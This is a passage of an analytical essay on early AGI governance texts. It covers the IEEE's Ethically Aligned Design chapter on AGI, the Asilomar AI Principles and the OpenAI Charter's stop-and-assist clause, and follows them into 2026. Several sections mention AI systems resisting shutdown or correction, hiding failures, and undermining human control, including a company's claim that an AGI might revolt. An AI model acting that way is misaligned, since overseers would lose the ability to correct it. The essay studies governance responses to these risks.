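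The fourth issue was the scale of the change, which the committee compared to the agricultural and industrial revolutions. It wanted researchers to share safety work across companies and borders. It also wanted them to be able to tell the wider research community, without fear of retribution, if their laboratory was falling behind on safety. The committee was less sure about openness for other results, and advised weighing the risks of disclosure against the benefits.

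The chapter ends with a norm that Bostrom called the common good principle in *Superintelligence*: people should develop superintelligence solely to benefit everyone, and it should serve moral ideals that many people share. Principle 23 of the Asilomar principles used nearly the same words a few weeks later. In the chapter's opening summary, the committee applied the norm more widely, to all "highly capable transformative AI systems", and recommended that researchers and developers adopt it. In the last paragraph, it encouraged them to do so. The committee did not say how to judge whether a project benefits all humanity, and a company could claim to meet the principle simply by selling a useful product.

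### A small research literature

The committee cited 18 works by named researchers, all from 2008 or later and eight from 2016. Bostrom wrote three of them. The committee took its warning about badly specified goals from Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Amodei and colleagues, and the idea of review boards for AI projects from Roman Yampolskiy and Joshua Fox. Paul Christiano supplied a concept related to "safe by design".

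The committee had close ties to the researchers who wrote this literature. Malo Bourgon, one of its two chairs, worked at MIRI, as did Yudkowsky, Soares and Jessica Taylor, the first author of another paper on the list. The other chair, Richard Mallah, worked at the Future of Life Institute.

This closeness explains why the chapter is so specific. Few people outside the group had thought about how an off switch might fail, and a committee of generalists would probably have written something vaguer. But the committee cited no one who doubted that such systems were coming or would seek resources by default, even though the AAAI told the White House that same year that most AI researchers were sceptical about superintelligence. The chapter therefore shows that a standards body was willing to publish these ideas, but it is weak evidence of how many engineers agreed with them.

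### The complaint about "hype and fear"

The IEEE received more than 200 pages of comments on version 1. One small company, Artificial General Intelligence Inc., posted its reply on the blogging site Steemit on 12 January 2017. It objected to the document as a whole, without singling out the chapter on AGI. It argued that nobody had shown AGI to be anywhere close, and that the IEEE had failed to separate pure research from product development. It said that driverless cars put lives at risk and need ethical oversight, but that academic research on AGI does not. It concluded that the IEEE's "umbrella thinking" produced "nothing more than hype and fear" and could slow important work.

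The first part of the complaint largely doesn't apply to the chapter, since the committee never claimed that AGI was near. Its recommendations depend on how capable a system becomes, regardless of when. The company also undercut its own case that there was nothing to fear by warning that a true AGI would set its own goals, might resent being "a slave" and could revolt. It assumed that the system would want freedom and that people would frustrate that desire, whereas the idea of corrigibility is to build a system with no motive to resist.

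The point about research is more serious. The committee addressed its five goals to "all AI research teams" and wanted review boards involved from a project's first day, so its advice did apply to pure research. The two sides disagree about when a dangerous choice becomes hard to reverse. If early design decisions determine how safe a system can be, as the C analogy suggests, oversight at the product stage comes too late. But if today's research has little to do with whatever becomes AGI, early review takes time without protecting anyone. The committee's case for early action was reasonable for teams that set out to build very capable systems, but much weaker for everyone else.

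### Version 2

Version 2 came out in December 2017. The outline in Explore AI Ethics' *Ethically Aligned Design* (2017) shows that the chapter kept its title and all four issues. The Initiative had replaced "artificial intelligence" with "autonomous and intelligent systems" throughout, and the committee had toned down some headings. Version 1 had warned about retrofitting safety into "future, more generally capable, AI systems", while Version 2 said that designing for safety may be much harder late in the design lifecycle than early on. Version 2 also dropped the agricultural revolution from the comparison of scale and kept only the industrial one.

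Ethically Aligned Design grew from over 80 issues to over 120, while the chapter on AGI still had four, so its share of the issues fell from about a twentieth to about a thirtieth.

IEEE's *EADv2 Feedback* contains the public's replies to version 2. More than a dozen came from groups of engineering students at the University of Virginia, so the file doesn't indicate how common an opinion was. Karen Rivoire, a human-resources specialist, objected to the imagery but not to the technical advice. She wrote that "fear mongering does not work" and wanted an end to pictures of robots taking over.

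Emil Vlad, an engineer, made a more practical criticism, apparently of the safe-by-design recommendation. He agreed with it in theory but said that companies often neglect such care even in existing automated systems, because managers are under pressure to cut costs and meet deadlines. He wanted the law to make companies pay for the risks and accidents they cause. Ross Nippoldt, a software tester, thought self-regulation had failed in one industry after another and asked for unbiased outside checks. Both comments point to a gap in the chapter, which relied on research teams and their employers to act against their own commercial interests.

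In a comment on another chapter, Vlad pointed out that stopping is not always safe. An aircraft's flight-management system has to keep working in a backup mode, because a complete failure in the air can cause an accident. The same applies to corrigibility. If a hospital or power grid depends on an AI system, its operators need both a system that allows shutdown and a safe way to do without it.

### Left out of the first edition

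In 2019 the IEEE published the finished version of *Ethically Aligned Design*, which it called the first edition. IEEE (2023) counted more than 700 volunteers and over 500 pages of feedback across the three versions.

| Version | Date | People involved | Chapters | Chapter on AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | December 2016 | over 100 | 8 | yes, with four issues |
| Version 2 | December 2017 | over 250 | 13 | yes, with the same four issues reworded |
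| First edition | 2019 | over 700 across all versions | 11 | no |

In the acknowledgements of the first edition of IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design*, the Initiative thanked three committees whose chapters it could not include "for timing reasons". The chapters covered AGI and superintelligence, autonomous weapons, and extended reality (technology that mixes the physical world with virtual ones). They could appear in *Ethically Aligned Design* or another IEEE publication after they had finished review and the IEEE had accepted them.

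The IEEE therefore postponed the chapter but did not formally reject it. Timing is a believable reason for a volunteer project, but it does not fully explain the omission, because the chapters on AGI and weapons had existed since 2016, while four of the five chapters new in 2017 were ready in time. The mention of acceptance by the IEEE suggests that the omitted chapters still needed further approval, which may have been harder to obtain for AGI and weapons, the two most contentious subjects in the original document. This is only an inference, and it does not explain why the chapter on extended reality was also left out. Nothing in the first edition connects the omission of the AGI chapter with the complaints about fear.

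For readers who went straight to the finished book, the effect was much the same as if the chapter had been rejected. The executive summary comes closest to the chapter's subject when it recommends that government and industry identify decisions they should never delegate to autonomous and intelligent systems, and adopt rules to keep those decisions under human control. None of the 11 standards projects the IEEE listed in 2017 was about AGI either. The closest, P7009, covered fail-safe design, including procedures for measuring and certifying how safely an autonomous system fails, but the committee had wanted fail-safes only as a second line of defence.

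### Review triggers and today's capability thresholds

The idea of defining warning signs in advance has since become common among AI companies. At the Seoul summit in 2024, companies promised to set capability thresholds. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability that a developer defines beforehand, along with the safeguards required once a model reaches it. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is a useful comparison with the IEEE text because both cover self-improvement.

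OpenAI's framework sets two levels, High and Critical, in three fields: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. One sign of the Critical level in self-improvement is that a model produces a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months. The IEEE committee had referred only to "rapid self-improvement". OpenAI's test is hard to apply because people have to agree on what counts as a generation, but they can at least use figures when they argue about it.

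The framework also requires OpenAI to test its models for the listed abilities, while the IEEE committee left open who would watch for a trigger and how. The consequences differ even more. Under the framework, a model at the High level must have sufficient safeguards before OpenAI deploys it, and one at the Critical level needs them during development too. Under the IEEE text, a trigger leads to another review, and the organisation decides what happens after that.

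In some respects the IEEE committee asked for more than OpenAI's framework does. It wanted impartial experts, whereas OpenAI's framework has an internal advisory group make recommendations to the company's own leaders. The committee's first trigger also covers dangers that nobody has listed. For example, a model that did twice as well as its developers predicted across a wide range of tasks would warrant a special review under the IEEE text, even if it stayed below every named threshold. However, if a model reached a dangerous level of skill in biology exactly when its developers expected, the thresholds would apply but none of the committee's three triggers would.

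The IEEE's trigger for a failure of corrigibility has no exact counterpart in OpenAI's three fields, which concern a system's capabilities rather than its behavior. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework comes closer, with a level for models that are stealthy and aware enough of their situation to undermine human control. That threshold can give a warning before a model has resisted anyone. The IEEE's trigger applies only after an actual failure, which a capable system might hide, so a developer has good reason to use both.

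## The Asilomar AI Principles of 2017

In January 2017, the Future of Life Institute held a conference at Asilomar, California, where the AAAI panel had met eight years before. The conference adopted 23 principles, the last of which is nearly the same as Bostrom's common good principle, which the IEEE committee had used to end its chapter on AGI a few weeks earlier. Five of the principles come under the heading "Longer-term Issues" and mostly concern systems far more capable than those of the time. The institute wanted wording that almost everyone at a gathering of researchers, executives, lawyers and philosophers would accept, whereas a small committee of specialists had written the IEEE chapter.

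### From Puerto Rico to Asilomar

The Future of Life Institute had held an earlier conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. Its scientific committee included the three founders of DeepMind and both chairs of the AAAI panel, Horvitz and Selman. *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists one session on how and when people might create human-level AI and another on whether an intelligence explosion was "science or fiction". The speakers at the latter included Bostrom, Selman, Elon Musk and Jaan Tallinn, the Skype founder who helped pay for the meeting. The organisers kept journalists out so that people would talk freely.

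The Future of Life Institute's open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), followed within days. It called for more research on making capable systems robust and beneficial, because "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". It did not mention AGI, superintelligence or extinction, which made it easy for people who disagreed about all three to sign. Bostrom and Yudkowsky signed, as did Oren Etzioni, who told a White House workshop the following year that AGI could wait. More than 11,000 people eventually signed, but the letter committed them only to the view that such research was worthwhile.

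Principles were harder to agree on than a call for research. The Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes how the organisers collected views from existing reports on AI and drafted a list of principles from the overlaps. They then surveyed the people who were coming and revised the list heavily. At Asilomar, small groups discussed the principles, improved some, added others and sometimes wrote several competing versions of one. The organisers then surveyed all the attendees on every version. Each of the 23 principles on the final list had the support of at least 90 per cent of attendees.

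That high threshold applied to each principle separately, so the whole list could have passed without any participant supporting all of it. If each participant had a 90 per cent chance of accepting each principle, independently of the rest, only about 9 per cent would have accepted all 23 (0.9²³ ≈ 0.09). Many of the objections probably came from the same people, so the real share was probably higher. The institute also chose whom to invite, so the vote is weak evidence of what AI researchers in general believed.

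People who signed afterwards endorsed the list as a whole. They included Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Stephen Hawking and Musk. By 2023, 1,797 AI and robotics researchers and 3,923 others had signed. Signatories did not have to report on anything or submit to checks. The organisers said in the Future of Life Institute's *FLI January, 2017 Newsletter* (2017) that they hoped the principles would provide "aspirational goals" and material for discussion.

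### Principle 5: racing and safety

Principle 5 is in the list's section on research, but it bears directly on how companies would build AGI. Teams developing AI "should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards". The principle is unusually clear about who has this duty, but it does not specify which standards count, what cooperation involves, or what the other teams should do if one refuses.

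In Conn's *Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?* (2017), the Harvard psychologist Joshua Greene called cutting corners selfish because a team that does it puts everyone at greater risk for its own gain. Conn also quoted Musk, who thought companies "kind of have to race" because a competitor would otherwise crush them. Both can be true. In this invented example, the first number in each cell is Lab A's payoff and the second is Lab B's.

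| | Lab B is careful | Lab B cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A is careful | 5, 5 | 1, 7 |
| Lab A cuts corners | 7, 1 | 3, 3 |

Each lab gets 2 more by cutting corners, whatever the other does. Both therefore cut corners and get 3, although both would have got 5 by being careful. A penalty of 3 for cutting corners would solve the problem, since a lab that cut corners would then get 4 instead of 5 against a careful rival and 0 instead of 1 against a careless one. But somebody has to detect the violation and impose the penalty, and Principle 5 provides for neither. Susan Craw, an AI professor, told Conn that corner-cutting would be hard to police except through people accepting the principle.

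John Havens of the IEEE was more hopeful, because he thought careful work also makes a better and more trusted product. If customers reward care enough, cutting corners becomes unprofitable and no penalty is needed. This may be true for faults that customers notice quickly, but it is less likely for a rare catastrophe, which would mostly harm people who never bought the product.

### Principle 19: capability caution

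Under Principle 19, "we should avoid strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities", because there is no consensus about them. The White House had needed a consensus of experts to support its forecast, whereas the Asilomar participants treated the lack of consensus as a reason to rule out an assumption. Someone who gives superintelligence a 5 per cent chance this century and someone who gives it 95 per cent can both accept the principle, since neither assumes a firm limit. Only someone who is sure that machines can never pass some level would have to reject it.

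The principle achieved this agreement by requiring very little. "We" could mean the signatories, all researchers or everyone, and the only requirement is to avoid a belief. "Strong" is also undefined. The White House's claim that general AI was "very unlikely" within 20 years would probably be consistent with the principle, because it concerns timing and sets no limit on what AI could eventually do.

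Conn found in *How Smart Can AI Get?* (2017) that researchers also accepted Principle 19 for quite different reasons. Roman Yampolskiy wanted safety researchers to assume maximum capability, as cryptographers assume the worst case. Guruduth Banavar of IBM did not want "artificial limits on how advanced AI can be", which is closer to arguing for ambition than for caution. Dan Weld of the University of Washington agreed as a scientist but disliked the hint that superhuman AI was coming soon, which he thought would distract people from nearer problems such as job losses.

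Conn's own summary went further than the principle, saying it was safer to assume there are no upper limits. In *The capability caution principle and the principle of maximal awkwardness*, Anders Sandberg of the Future of Humanity Institute pointed out that declining to assume a limit is not the same as assuming there is none. He wrote that the principle works in both directions, so people should not count on a super-smart system to solve their problems, for example by monitoring another such system. He still wanted designers to prepare for the most awkward possibility, which in AI safety is that the technology succeeds radically and soon.

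### Principle 20: importance

According to Principle 20, advanced AI could bring "a profound change in the history of life on Earth", so people should plan for it and manage it with "commensurate care and resources". The principle does not specify who should do the planning, what level of care and resources would be commensurate, or when AI counts as "advanced". In Conn's *Preparing for the Biggest Change in Human History* (2017), Toby Walsh, a signatory, complained that one could replace "advanced AI" in the principle with any technology that changes society, including the steam engine. Kay Firth-Butterfield, another signatory, expected profound change well before AI became advanced.

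Even so, the Future of Life Institute later appealed to Principle 20 in *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, its 2023 letter calling for a six-month halt to training the most powerful systems. The institute wrote that the level of planning the principle called for was not happening.

### Principle 21: risks and expected impact

Principle 21 uses the stronger verb "must" in requiring that planning and mitigation for risks from AI, "especially catastrophic or existential risks", be "commensurate with their expected impact". A risk's expected impact is its probability multiplied by the harm it would do.

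The White House committee had argued that near-term policy should be almost the same whether or not fears of superintelligence were justified. Under Principle 21, the right amount of effort depends on how likely the danger is, but the principle gives no probability. Two signatories could therefore both follow it and still disagree about how much effort to make. If they agreed on how bad a catastrophe would be, but one put its probability at 1 per cent and the other at one in a hundred million, the first should want a million times as much effort as the second.

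The researchers whom Conn interviewed for *Can We Properly Prepare for the Risks of Superintelligent AI?* (2017) read the principle very differently:

- Yampolskiy thought that even a small chance of extinction outweighed everything else.
- Selman was "quite certain" that the risk was above zero, and wanted part of the research community to take it seriously.
- Anca Dragan of Berkeley worried about an immediate problem, that people are bad at specifying goals and so get behaviour they did not want.
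- Weld was happy to endorse the principle but uneasy about its implied premise that AI has a significant chance of posing an existential risk.

Weld thought a system's immediate danger depended more on its power to act than on its intelligence. Knight Capital's trading program lost $440 million in 45 minutes, while DeepMind's far more intelligent AlphaGo could only play Go.

Patrick Lin, a philosopher who also signed, objected to the arithmetic. He imagined a catastrophe affecting everyone with a probability of 0.000001 per cent, and feared that such large harms would "break the formula every time". With 8 billion people alive, however, his example comes to only 80 expected deaths, too few to dominate the calculation. The problem arises when the calculation includes future generations. If extinction would also prevent 10 quadrillion future lives, the same probability gives an expected loss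 of 100 million lives, and the answer depends almost entirely on a number nobody can check. Principle 21 mentions existential risk but does not specify whether unborn people count.

Nate Soares, who ran MIRI at the time, raised what seems to be the best objection, that attention should be proportional to how useful it is, whatever the size of the risk. Suppose one risk has an expected loss of 1,000, and a year's work would reduce it by 0.1 per cent, or 1. Another has an expected loss of 100, and the same work would reduce it by 5 per cent, or 5. Under Principle 21, the larger risk would get ten times as much effort, although a year's work on the smaller one does five times as much good. A defender could reply that people often learn whether a problem is tractable only by working on it, but that justifies some exploratory research on a large risk, not effort in proportion to its size.

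### California's endorsement and the complaint about self-regulation

The California Legislature endorsed the principles in 2018. Kevin Kiley, a member of the State Assembly, introduced a resolution in April, and according to the Future of Life Institute's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018), the Senate passed it unanimously in August. The resolution, *ACR-215 23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2018), expresses support for the principles as "guiding values" for AI development and related public policy. It created no offence, agency or reporting duty, so it remained soft law even though a legislature had passed it.

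Five years later, the Assembly voted 74 to 0 for a second resolution, the California Legislature's *ACR 96* (2023), and sent it to the Senate. A California State Assembly committee analysis called it "virtually identical" to the first and found the principles as relevant as ever, despite rapid change in the technology. The principles have aged well largely because they contain no dates, measurements or named systems that could become outdated.

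*Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024) took a much harsher view, arguing that the process assumed that the people who develop and use a technology are best placed to set the terms of debate and regulation. Blue and Hogan contrasted the 2017 conference, which people with a financial interest in AI helped organise, with the 1975 meeting on recombinant DNA at the same site, which publicly funded scientists led. Paul Berg, who organised the 1975 meeting, had warned that it would be too late for this kind of self-governance once corporate scientists dominated a field. Blue and Hogan also noted that leading critics of present-day AI, such as Timnit Gebru and Joy Buolamwini, were absent from both the conference and the list of signatories.

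These critics are right about the process, since the institute invited the participants and the public had no say in the wording. Their reading of the text is less convincing. They wrote that the principles assume AI will develop superintelligence, but Principle 19 only warns against assuming limits on future AI capabilities, and Principle 23 applies only if somebody sets out to build superintelligence. The principles also do not rule out regulation. Most of them do not specify who must act, which leaves developers to regulate themselves unless a government steps in.

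In the *Asilomar AI Principles*, the Future of Life Institute defends its method in general terms, saying that meetings of experts from industry and academia can "significantly improve common understanding". This answers the complaint about expertise but not the one about democracy. In February 2026 the institute's president, Max Tegmark, said that people's safety and rights "must not be at the mercy of a company's internal policy", and asked lawmakers to write limits into law.

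### Principle 22: recursive self-improvement, tested in 2026

Principle 22 comes closest to a rule. Under it, AI systems "designed to recursively self-improve or self-replicate" in a way that could rapidly increase their quality or quantity "must be subject to strict safety and control measures". This requirement is mandatory and applies whether or not people agree that a system is AGI, although such systems were hypothetical in 2017.

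Companies now report that AI does a good deal of AI research. Anthropic (2026), in *When AI builds itself*, said that its model Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code it merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, still under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. OpenAI (2026), in *Research acceleration*, said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

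The companies produced these figures about themselves, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude led. The share of code is also a poor guide to the speed of research. If writing code takes 40 per cent of a project's time and AI eliminates four-fifths of that, the project takes 68 per cent as long as before. Research then goes about one and a half times as fast, and less than that once people have checked the code. OpenAI's system also needs a lot of help. People had to intervene in more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026).

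Outside evidence is mixed. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Two cases are too few to settle much, but they suggest that agents' judgement about research lags behind their ability to write and run code.

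Whether Principle 22 already applies depends on the words "designed to". Anthropic and OpenAI sell their models as general products and also use them to build the next ones, with people still choosing the direction. On a narrow reading, such a model is not designed to improve itself, even if the process as a whole has that effect. On a broad reading, the principle applies because the companies designed the process. The broad reading makes more sense, because the danger comes from the speed of improvement, not the developers' intentions. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay calling for a slower pace, that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry".

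Some researchers fit even the narrow reading. Clune argued in *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks* that people will inevitably build self-improving AI, so those who care about safety should work on it. The organisers of an April 2026 workshop at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, called recursive self-improvement "a concrete systems problem" and said the field still lacked principled methods and evaluations for it.

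No agreed set of "strict safety and control measures" appears to exist. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* reports broad agreement that self-improving systems need a new kind of oversight but "no consensus on what that should look like". OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and the White House Accord are partial substitutes, but OpenAI judges its own models under the framework, and the accord gives auditors no common test. OpenAI and Anthropic have each paused some training this year over safety problems, on their own terms. Nine years after Asilomar, developers are doing something close to what Principle 22 describes, but each company still mostly decides for itself how to apply the measures it requires.

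### Principle 23 and the call for a prohibition

Under Principle 23, people should develop superintelligence only "in the service of widely shared ethical ideals" and for all humanity, "rather than one state or organization". The principle adds the last phrase to Bostrom's wording. In Conn's *Patrick Lin Interview* (2017), Lin called the principle perhaps the most ambitious of the set and asked whose ethics would count, since everyone thinks their own are best. The principle also leaves open who decides whether a project qualifies, though in practice the developer probably would.

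In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which also published the Asilomar Principles, released a far more restrictive text, the Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence at least until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably. The institute has since counted more than 134,000 signatures.

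Principle 23 allows development if the purpose is good and does not mention safety, while the Statement prohibits development until its conditions are met. A well-meaning laboratory that could not control its system would satisfy Principle 23 but violate the Statement's prohibition. A government might also build a system that scientists agree is controllable, with its public's enthusiastic support, and use it to dominate other countries. That could meet the Statement's conditions but would breach Principle 23. Someone worried about both accidents and the misuse of power would want both sets of conditions.

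How each text came about partly explains the difference. A prohibition would have been unlikely to win 90 per cent support at a conference full of people building AI, whereas a petition needs only the people who agree with it. The institute's leaders have also become more explicit about what they want to stop. In *Keep The Future Human*, its co-founder Anthony Aguirre argued for preventing the development of full AGI as well as superintelligence, while letting companies continue to develop narrow systems and some general systems that do not exceed human level.

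The Statement does not specify who would impose the prohibition, how they would measure scientific consensus or public support, or at what point a very capable system becomes a superintelligent one. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*, a recorded debate with Tegmark, the policy writer Dean Ball opposed a ban and stressed experimentation, competition and the practical obstacles. Experimentation is a difficulty for the Statement because, without testing systems close to superintelligence, scientists may be unable to agree that it is controllable. The Statement's supporters can answer that researchers may still study weaker systems, and that if those studies never produce a consensus, nobody should build the stronger ones.

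## The OpenAI Charter of 2018

In April 2018 OpenAI, then a nonprofit research laboratory, published a Charter of about a page. In it, OpenAI promised that if a rival that took safety seriously was about to build AGI first, it would stop competing with that rival and help it instead. The Asilomar AI Principles had asked developers to cooperate on safety, but did not say what a developer should do in that situation. Few early statements on AGI specify who must do what, and when, and the Charter came from an organisation that was trying to build AGI.

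### AGI defined by economic value

The Charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is close to Müller and Bostrom's "high-level machine intelligence" but harder to meet, because the systems must outperform people and work with little supervision. Compared with the usual definition of AGI, it requires better performance over a narrower range of tasks. A system that ran most businesses better than people do would count even if it could not learn a new board game.

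The Charter's economic test lets people argue from wages, hours and output without agreeing on what intelligence is, but whether a system outperforms people at "most" work depends on how work is measured. Suppose office work earns 60 per cent of all wages and takes up 45 per cent of working hours. A system that outperforms people at all office work, and at nothing else, would be AGI if work is measured by wages but not if it is measured by hours.

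### The four headings

OpenAI arranged its commitments under four headings:

- **Broadly distributed benefits.** OpenAI would use any influence over AGI for everyone's benefit and avoid uses that "unduly concentrate power". It called its duty to humanity its primary fiduciary duty, while expecting to need a great deal of money.
- **Long-term safety.** It would do the research needed to make AGI safe and encourage others to adopt it. The promise about rivals is also here.
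- **Technical leadership.** It had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities, because policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough.
- **Cooperative orientation.** It would work with other institutions, but expected safety and security concerns to make it publish less of its research.

The Charter's commitment to leadership is in tension with its promise about rivals, since a laboratory at the cutting edge helps to create the race it fears. OpenAI reconciled the two near the start of the Charter by saying it would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others to achieve it. On that view, leadership is only a means, and OpenAI can give it up once someone else can safely complete the mission.

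### The stop-and-assist clause

OpenAI feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race that left no time for safety precautions. It committed to "stop competing with and start assisting" a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" if one came close to building AGI before OpenAI did.

The Charter does not specify who judges whether a project is value-aligned and safety-conscious, so by default OpenAI does, and it has an interest in finding fault with competitors. The standard is also unclear, because "value-aligned" could describe either the people running the project or the system they are building. A very strict reading would probably exclude every leading laboratory of 2026, including OpenAI.

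OpenAI indicated what "close" means by writing that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". This is more precise than anything in the Asilomar principles, but it depends on a forecast, and the rival usually has the best evidence for making one. The words "typical" and "might" also leave OpenAI free to use a different trigger.

A hypothetical case shows how much judgement the clause requires. A laboratory called Northlight announces that it has a 60 per cent chance of building AGI within two years. OpenAI's analysts put the chance at 40 per cent, and an outside panel puts it at 52 per cent. OpenAI can rely on its own analysts and continue competing.

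Suppose it accepts the panel's figure instead. It still has to decide whether Northlight is a safety-conscious project, and reasonable people could disagree about that. Northlight publishes its safety research and once delayed a model for six months, but its agents broke into another company's network last year.

OpenAI must also decide whether Northlight is close to building AGI "before we do". If OpenAI also gives itself a 52 per cent chance of building AGI within two years, neither laboratory is ahead. If the two chances are independent, there is a 77 per cent chance that at least one laboratory succeeds in that time (1 − 0.48² ≈ 0.77). This is the kind of race OpenAI feared, but the clause may not require OpenAI to do anything, because the clause works best when one laboratory has a clear lead.

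If OpenAI decides to help, it must still agree terms with Northlight, because the Charter leaves the specifics to "case-by-case agreements". Northlight might want OpenAI's computers but not its staff, or refuse to show OpenAI its work. Competition authorities might also object to two leading companies agreeing not to compete. If the talks fail, the Charter provides no fallback, deadline, outside judge or penalty.

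This flexibility is defensible, since OpenAI could not know in 2018 who its rivals would be, and a rigid rule might have obliged it to help a reckless one. But it could have kept the terms flexible and still named an independent panel to decide when the conditions had been met.

### What a laboratory gives up by helping

OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) described the clause as one part of a structure meant to give the company the right incentives. Another part was a cap on shareholders' returns. The cap supports the clause, because a laboratory is more likely to keep its promise if it would lose less money by doing so.

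Suppose, with invented numbers, that safe AGI is worth 100 to a laboratory no matter who builds it, and that a catastrophe is worth 0. The laboratory that builds safe AGI first also gets a private prize worth 50. If two laboratories race, the chance of a safe outcome is 80 per cent, and the trailing laboratory wins in 40 per cent of the safe outcomes. If the trailing laboratory helps the leader instead, the chance of a safe outcome rises to 90 per cent, but the trailing laboratory has no chance of the prize.

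Racing is then worth 0.8 × (100 + 0.4 × 50) = 96 to the trailing laboratory, and helping is worth 0.9 × 100 = 90. So the laboratory races, although everyone without a stake in the prize would be better off if it helped. If a cap reduces the prize from 50 to 30, racing is worth 89.6 and helping becomes slightly better.

OpenAI's cap on investor returns was high. Mint's *OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission* (2026) reports that Microsoft, which first invested $1 billion in 2019, could receive up to 100 times its initial investment. Returns that large could still encourage a race to develop AGI. OpenAI's restructuring in 2025 removed the caps.

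### The Partnership on AI and Google

Other companies' statements from the same years did not address artificial general intelligence or superintelligence. Amazon, DeepMind, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI in September 2016. In its eight tenets, members promised to spread the benefits of AI, protect privacy and make the technology robust and trustworthy. Google published its AI Principles in June 2018, two months after the Charter. The company set seven objectives, such as avoiding unfair bias and testing for safety, and listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons.

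Neither text mentions AGI or superintelligence, although DeepMind, a founding member of the partnership and a sister company of Google, was openly trying to build AGI. The general duties would still apply to AGI, since a promise to test for safety applies however capable the system is. But neither addresses a race between developers.

Google's ban on weapons was easier to apply than OpenAI's clause because it took effect at once and required no forecast. Google dropped its bans on weapons and surveillance in February 2025.

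### The Charter after 2018

The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, with the clause worded as it was in 2018. OpenAI had meanwhile set up a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 and, in October 2025, turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must consider the public interest as well as shareholders. The original nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about a quarter of the shares.

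Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, reported that OpenAI had dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, found that the 2024 version was a single sentence about ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity". That sentence is almost the same as the Charter's mission sentence, which also lacks "safely". Critics saw the deletion as a retreat, but the Charter follows its mission sentence with promises about safety, so the loss is serious mainly if OpenAI no longer follows the Charter.

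The clause nearly disappeared in the restructuring. Not For Private Gain, a coalition critical of the change, wrote in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) that OpenAI's original proposal of December 2024 did not mention the Charter. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee the nonprofit, insisted on keeping it. A lawyer in the Delaware office called it "one of the key concessions that we got".

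The concession is weaker than it sounds. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the new company "will publish" the Charter, which "describes the principles" it will use to carry out its mission. A San Francisco court can settle disputes over the agreement, so California could probably act if OpenAI took the Charter down, but it would have more trouble forcing OpenAI to help a rival. Not For Private Gain noted that the clause on helping a rival would have to be in the company's certificate of incorporation to be legally binding, and the certificate does not include it. The agreement requires OpenAI to give California 21 days' notice before changing the company's mission, but not before changing the Charter.

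The agreement also includes a requirement that may support the clause more. On safety and security issues, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. If stopping a race counts as a safety issue, the directors could not refuse on the ground that it would cost investors money. OpenAI has not publicly explained what "safety and security" covers.

In April 2026, OpenAI published new principles that do not mention the Charter. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) expected that OpenAI would at times have to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. This resembles the Charter's stop-and-assist clause, but it specifies no triggering condition and includes no promise to stop competing. Altman also promised to be open about when, how and why the company's operating principles changed.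 In June, OpenAI (2026) said the new principles guide its work, so it now has two lists of principles and no public account of which takes priority.

The definition of AGI has also lost some of its practical importance. For years, Microsoft stood to lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. Willison (2026) traced the wording of that arrangement and found that the arrangement appeared to end on 27 April 2026, the day after Altman published the new principles.

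### Calls to apply the clause

At least one essay, summarised in Feedbagel's *OpenAI's Charter Commitment to Surrender AGI Race to Safety-Focused Competitors*, argues that the conditions have already been met because Anthropic is a value-aligned, safety-conscious project, and that OpenAI should therefore give up the race to it. The essay cites Anthropic's safety-focused culture and training methods, but the clause also requires the project to be close to AGI and ahead of OpenAI.

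The evidence on that is unclear. Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* (2026) reports that Anthropic had the higher annualised revenue, at $65 billion in July against about $50 billion for OpenAI in September. But revenue is a poor measure of how close a laboratory is to AGI. Metaculus forecasters' median date for general AI in July was October 2032, so they would probably say that no laboratory has yet met the two-year trigger.

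Not For Private Gain (2026) made a more modest request in September, asking OpenAI to confirm that it still stood by the clause and to describe how it had prepared to use it. This seems the right place to start, because OpenAI could choose judges, agree on a forecasting method and draft terms for assistance well before any rival qualified.

### The pledges and pauses of 2026

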